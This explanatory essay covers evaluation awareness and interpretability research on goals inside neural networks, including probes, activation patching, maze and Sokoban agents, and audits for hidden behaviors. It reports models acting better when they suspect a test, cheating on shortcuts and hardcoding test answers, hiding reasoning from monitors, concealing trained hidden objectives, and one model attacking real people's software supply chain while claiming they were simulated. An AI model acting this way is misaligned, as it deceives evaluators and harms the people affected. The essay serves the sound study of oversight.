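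Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and otherwise misbehaves 1% of the time. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs can reveal the problem, and the chance that all 40 look fine is 0.99^40, or about 67%. If the model never suspected a test, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be less than 1 in 20,000. Running more tests helps, but at that rate of suspicion only about 4% of the added runs could reveal the problem.

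A model can consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes recognizing a test from behaving differently because of it. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs of test awareness that investigators linked to a specific choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the behavior better or worse. Anthropic's August risk report had already listed two relevant limitations: evaluation awareness might be more prevalent than Anthropic believes, and models might have stronger covert capabilities.

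The effect varies between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another forum writer, peralice (2026), gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a single task, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 was able to recognize the shortcut as unwelcome, since the added line prevented most of the cheating without mentioning shortcuts.

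In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other. A low score can therefore come from a model that is able and willing to behave safely but has misunderstood what the evaluators want.

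Evaluators could try to settle such cases by reading a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they have difficulty sustaining this over very long texts.

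A model's stated reasoning may also explain its behavior poorly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people outside the AISI security test it was taking. In simulations of the incident, the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If it believed these arguments, it attacked because it was mistaken about the facts. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In those cases it either failed to use what it knew or disregarded it, and its stated reasoning did not show which.

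Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested.

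## Looking for goals inside neural networks

A model's written explanation of its reasons is also behavior, so it leaves the same questions open. But researchers can also record every number the network computes and change any of them. Reading a traditional chess engine's source code can settle questions that its behavior leaves open.

The parts of a trained network aren't labeled, so it is easy to identify the wrong one as the goal. In the CoinRun agents, the part that looked most like an evaluation function did not match the agents' behavior.

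### Reading information and changing it

Researchers train a **probe**, like those in the sandbagging audit, to predict information from a network's activity. Friedman and Duede, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, give the example of testing whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones. Researchers record the model's activity while it processes "China is bigger than the Vatican" and many other statements, and label each recording according to whether the statement is true or false. The probe's only input is a recording, so if it labels new ones correctly, the model's activity contains information about truth, or about something that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed.

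A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information it detects. To find out whether some activity influences behavior, researchers have to change it. In **activation patching**, they run the network on two inputs, copy part of its activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. Suppose an agent turns right toward some cheese, and researchers copy in activity from a run where the cheese was on the left. If the agent now turns left, that activity affects its choice. If it still turns right, the copied activity may be irrelevant, or the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

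### A language model's map of a grid

Raghu Arghal and colleagues applied both methods in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied how GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, navigated grids written as text. Each grid had symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and the model's position. The researchers prompted the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from fully open spaces to mazes. The model's move lay on a shortest path 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest.

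A wrong move could mean that the model was not pursuing the goal, that it planned badly, or that it was mistaken about where things were. Arghal and colleagues tested the last possibility with a probe that predicted what was in each cell from the cell's coordinates and the model's activity just before the model began to reason. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted values, identified 39.1% of cells correctly on 11-by-11 grids. A nonlinear probe, which can combine values in more complicated ways, identified 75.7% correctly on those grids and around 70% on the other sizes.

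The resulting maps were blurred. The probe nearly always labeled the goal's cell correctly, but it often labeled neighboring cells as the goal too. The single most probable cells for the goal and for the model were, on average, less than two steps from the true positions, even on the largest grids.

They then calculated which moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Averaged across grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They concluded that a substantial share of the model's failures came from inaccurate representations of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

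An appendix gives the reverse figure, the share of moves that were wrong on the decoded map but right on the true grid. We can use these rates and the overall accuracies to sort every 1,000 moves into four groups.

| Moves out of 1,000 | 7-by-7 grids | 15-by-15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 887 | 656 |
| Right only on the true grid | 86 | 131 |
| Right only on the decoded map | 13 | 128 |
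| Wrong on both | 14 | 85 |

If the decoded map matched the model's beliefs exactly and the model planned well, the map should predict the model's moves better than the true grid does. But the two predict moves about equally well on the largest grids, and the true grid does much better on the smallest. The map is therefore at best a noisy estimate of the model's beliefs.

Arghal and colleagues suspect the problem comes from forcing the blurred map to give one position each for the goal and the model. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps fitted the model's moves better than the true grid did. But more candidates also make more moves count as right, so some improvement was guaranteed.

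Coincidence may explain part of the 57.9% as well. On an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead toward the goal, so many wrong moves will look correct even on a map that misplaces the goal at random. The share was in fact highest (88.4%) on the most open grids where the model made any mistakes, and lowest (37.4%) in mazes. A comparison with maps that have equally large errors in random directions would help measure the effect of coincidence. Without it, the result suggests that false beliefs cause some failures, but 57.9% is probably an overestimate.

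### What the decoded map takes for granted

Arghal and colleagues calculated the right moves on a decoded map by assuming that the model aims to reach the goal cell and plans perfectly. They therefore fixed two of the three unknowns, reward and planning, and attributed the behavior these didn't explain to the third, the model's beliefs. But a model with accurate beliefs about the grid and poor planning could make some of the same moves.

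The researchers also chose the probe's label, "goal." The model has to represent where that cell is whether it moves toward the cell or avoids it. The probe therefore shows that the model has this information, but not what the model uses it for.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model sometimes has a competing aim. When they put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When one of two equally short paths contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key. The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. Collecting the key may have been an aim in itself, or the model may have had a false belief that it needed the key to reach the goal.

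They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity. The decoder had to produce all ten at once, so that it could not work out later moves from earlier ones. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activity recorded before the model reasoned and 66.5% using activity recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the next five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, which is far above chance. Larger decoders did not consistently do better, which suggests that the decoder was not simply solving the mazes itself. Between the same two points, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. As the model settled on a move, its activity seems to have held less information about the grid and more about what to do next.

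The patching experiments test most directly whether the model acts on any of this. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the model or the goal, and chose them so that no move was right in both. They then copied activity from one run into the other at several places, including those where the probes had worked. In 456 runs, copying a single layer never changed the model's move. Copying all layers at once did change it, at least at the grid tokens and at the last token before the answer. As a control, they copied activity between grids with the same right move, and the model's move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

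Copying every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so it reveals little about how the model uses its map. Editing only the layer from which the probe read the map had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information may be spread over many layers, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that the decoded map affects the model's behavior.

### A maze network with editable cheese

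In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found such a link in a much smaller network. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

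Three distances predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy. At the same walking distance, the agent was more likely to go for the cheese if it was closer to the fork in a straight line. A perfect planner would consider only the walking distance. The agent may want nearby cheese more, or it may just be better at noticing it.

About halfway through the network, one layer contains 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the numbers were high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity of these channels with activity from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. When they instead set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value, the agent often went to the corresponding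 spot, although there was no cheese there. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as goal representations that an experimenter can retarget. But the channels represent where the cheese is, which in a person we would call a belief. The edited agent may have a new destination, or it may still want cheese and mistakenly believe that the cheese is at the edited spot.

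An appendix to their paper favors the second explanation. The researchers computed a "cheese vector", which is the network's activity with cheese in the maze minus its activity without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent seek cheese less, and often changed its behavior in the same way as removing the cheese from the picture, though the two effects differed in a few mazes. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, although one might expect it to if the vector represented how much the agent wanted cheese.

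The maze network cannot take instructions, but a language model that navigates a grid could, which would allow a clearer test. Researchers could tell the model to avoid the cheese and then make the same edit. The model should then avoid the edited spot if the edit means "the cheese is here", but still approach it if the edit means "go here".

### Plans inside Sokoban players

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given an explicit model of how the game works.

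The network's activity has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. One linear probe used these numbers to predict whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate.

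To test whether the plans guided the agent, the researchers built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 where a box could. They changed the activity on the short route toward the probe's pattern for "never", and added a pattern that pointed to the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The last column gives the range across the three layers for edits that used random patterns.

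| Route to be changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

This is good evidence that the network makes plans and acts on them. A lookup table might play the same moves, so watching the agent's games could never rule one out. Looking inside the network does rule it out for this agent, because a table would contain no plan to edit.

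*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined a network with the same kind of design and found a plan readable without a probe. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, a high value on a square meant that a box or the agent would move in a certain direction from there. Erasing what these channels stored from earlier steps cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Editing the channels for box movements produced the intended move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a probe. For the agent's movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes had also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan, so even a probe that finds a real plan may read it partly from activity that does not affect behavior.

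This network's goal is harder to locate. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so short routes scored higher, and the trained agent generally takes them. The values in the path channels resemble a map of how good each move would be, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them, but they do not record how long a route is. The network extends all routes by a few squares at a time, and the first one to connect a box to a target tends to suppress the others. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

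We could say that the agent wants to finish quickly and plans accordingly, or that it only wants the boxes on the targets and its way of planning happens to find short routes first. Both descriptions fit the mechanism. Their predictions would differ if the network found a shorter route after settling on a longer one. An agent that wanted to save steps should then switch, but this network has no record of route lengths to compare.

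Taufeeque and colleagues therefore treat the preference for short routes as part of the planning. In their view, the network has learned a value function that differs harmlessly from its training reward, which makes it a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The evidence for the search is strong, but the claim that the network's goal differs from the training reward depends on counting only the path channels, and not the mechanism that extends the routes, as the value function.

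### Searching for a goal that nobody has named

The studies described so far started with a candidate goal, such as the cheese or the targets. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) tries to detect goal-directedness without starting from one. It compares two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's score is the probability of getting it the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way. If both ways are equally common and a classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from a reward function, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

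In simulated worlds with ten states, high-scoring policies were less likely to stay in one place and tended to keep more states within reach, both signs of an agent that keeps its options open.

Xu and Rivera then tried a similar idea on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned it on math problems in two ways, scoring either every token of a text or just one token chosen at random. They meant the second to resemble a reward that an agent receives only rarely, which would require the agent to look further ahead. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two models by their internal activity. When they applied it to models fine-tuned on a different set of math problems, it correctly ranked them by how few tokens had been scored during training.

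This shows that a network's activity can contain traces of how developers trained it, but it is weak evidence about goals. Both models learned to predict the same kind of text, and neither had an obvious reason to look further ahead than the other. Scoring fewer tokens also gives a model less to learn from, so the classifier may have detected how much training had changed each model.

Auditors of language models try to find out what a particular model is hiding. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways and to conceal this objective, and three of four teams of human auditors discovered it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models, most of which would not admit to their hidden behavior when asked. The 14 behaviors included flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions and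 opposing AI regulation. For each behavior, they trained one pair of models on example conversations and another pair on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

The auditor was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model and use one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behavior. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the models. It used another AI model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format.

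Tools that used the models' internal activity helped only in some cases. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. When one tool added a pattern of activity associated with honesty, success fell to 22.3% overall. The models often confessed to misconduct they had not committed, so the auditor pursued false leads.

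Even useful internal evidence needed interpretation. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests without solving the problem. A tool that splits a network's activity into recognizable features found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The same tool helped more with a model that opposed AI regulation. The auditor exposed that opposition in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the tool, but in 15 with the best methods that used only prompts.

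Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the behaviors into the models directly, and such narrow training may leave traces that are easier to find. The auditor also had to identify only a behavior. According to its description, one model "secretly wants" users to become attached to it. An auditor who noticed that it kept steering conversations toward emotional topics would pass the test without having shown that the model wanted anything.

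### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers who find an internal mechanism that predicts a network's behavior and responds to edits as expected might still have found only one of several mechanisms that pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility in networks small enough for researchers to list many of the possible explanations.

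Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several sequences of simple logical steps can do this. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answers 1 if at least one is but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answers 1 if either is true. The methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so it seems that looking inside the network should show which one it uses.

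Méloux and colleagues tried the two main strategies researchers use for this. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that produces the right answers on its own, and then interpret its neurons. They found 85 such circuits and, on average, about 536 consistent ways to interpret each one as a series of logical steps. The second strategy is to start with a candidate method and look for neurons that carry out its steps. To check a match, researchers change an intermediate value in the method, make the corresponding change in the network, and see whether the two still give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate methods, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

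When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations under the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but not to one. Choosing only the simplest explanations also left more than one.

These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Many of the circuits overlap, and the researchers count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same method in different neurons. That difference in location may not matter to someone who wants to know the network's goal. The networks are also tiny, although Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits. But the two candidate methods that both matched perfectly differ in what the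 network is supposed to be computing. Nobody can list all the alternatives in a large language model, so researchers rarely know how many other explanations would have passed their tests.

The result also depends on how complicated an interpretation is allowed to be. If a layer of a network still contains all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe could calculate almost anything from that layer, including a plan or a score that the network itself never computes. The probe would then be doing the computation that researchers attribute to the network, much like the planner that ignores its reward and contains the whole policy. Arghal and colleagues therefore had to check that larger decoders did not perform better. Limiting the complexity of probes reduces this danger, but researchers have to choose the limits.

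Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. They also consider whether uniqueness matters, since an explanation that supports accurate predictions and edits may be good enough. Whether it is good enough for developers depends on whether the competing explanations still agree after the next upgrade. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a method that might help, which estimates whether two networks share the same interpretation without first identifying it. If the method proves reliable on large models, developers could check whether training had changed a model's mechanism even if they could not say which description of it was correct.

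### What makes an internal state a goal

The philosopher David Chalmers has argued for "propositional interpretability", which describes what happens inside an AI system in terms of attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the rain to stop. Arghal and colleagues present their decoded maps and plans as work of this kind. Researchers usually start by listing what a belief or desire does, then look for an internal state that does the same.

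Friedman and Duede object that a state can meet the listed criteria for belief without being a belief. A defense lawyer may take a client's innocence for granted throughout a trial without believing in it. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. Like a belief, it guides what a person says and has to fit with whatever else the person takes for granted. But people adjust their beliefs to the evidence, whereas what they accept also depends on the practical situation. A probe that detects which statements a model treats as true cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. To do that, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and watch what the model does.

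Examining an internal state on its own also can't show whether it is a desire, at least on one account that Friedman and Duede discuss. On that account, a state is a desire only if it disposes the system to act in ways that would bring about what the state represents if the system's beliefs were true. Friedman and Duede borrow an argument from neuroscience that someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never discover that birds fly. They think research on language models should start with behavior across many kinds of conversation, then look inside the model.

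They are right that a state's role in behavior determines what it is. The most convincing results from the maze and Sokoban networks came from edits that changed what the agents did. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observing behavior in more situations cannot be enough to separate goals from competences. Researchers can get a new kind of evidence by changing one part of the network, leaving the rest alone, and observing how the agent behaves. For example, they can activate the maze agent's cheese channels at a location without cheese, which would not happen in an ordinary maze.

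Evidence of this kind can rule out a lookup table, and in a well-understood network it can also show whether the network searches and how far ahead. To call one part "the goal", researchers also need a rule for what counts as a goal. One possible rule is that the goal is whatever they can change to make the agent use the same skills to reach a different outcome. The cheese channels fit this rule, but so would any belief about where the cheese is, because an agent that plans a good route to the wrong place also appears to have a new goal.

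Another possible rule is that the goal is whatever stays the same when the agent's abilities improve, but we would already need to know the goal to tell whether a change is an improvement. Developers would find such a rule useful because they want to know what will stay the same before they upgrade a system. Suppose someone changed the Sokoban network so that it extended every route all the way at once. Long and short routes would then connect at the same moment, and the agent would presumably lose its preference for short ones. If its goal is only to get the boxes onto the targets, it now plans faster and its goal is unchanged. If its goal is also to save steps, the change has damaged its planning.
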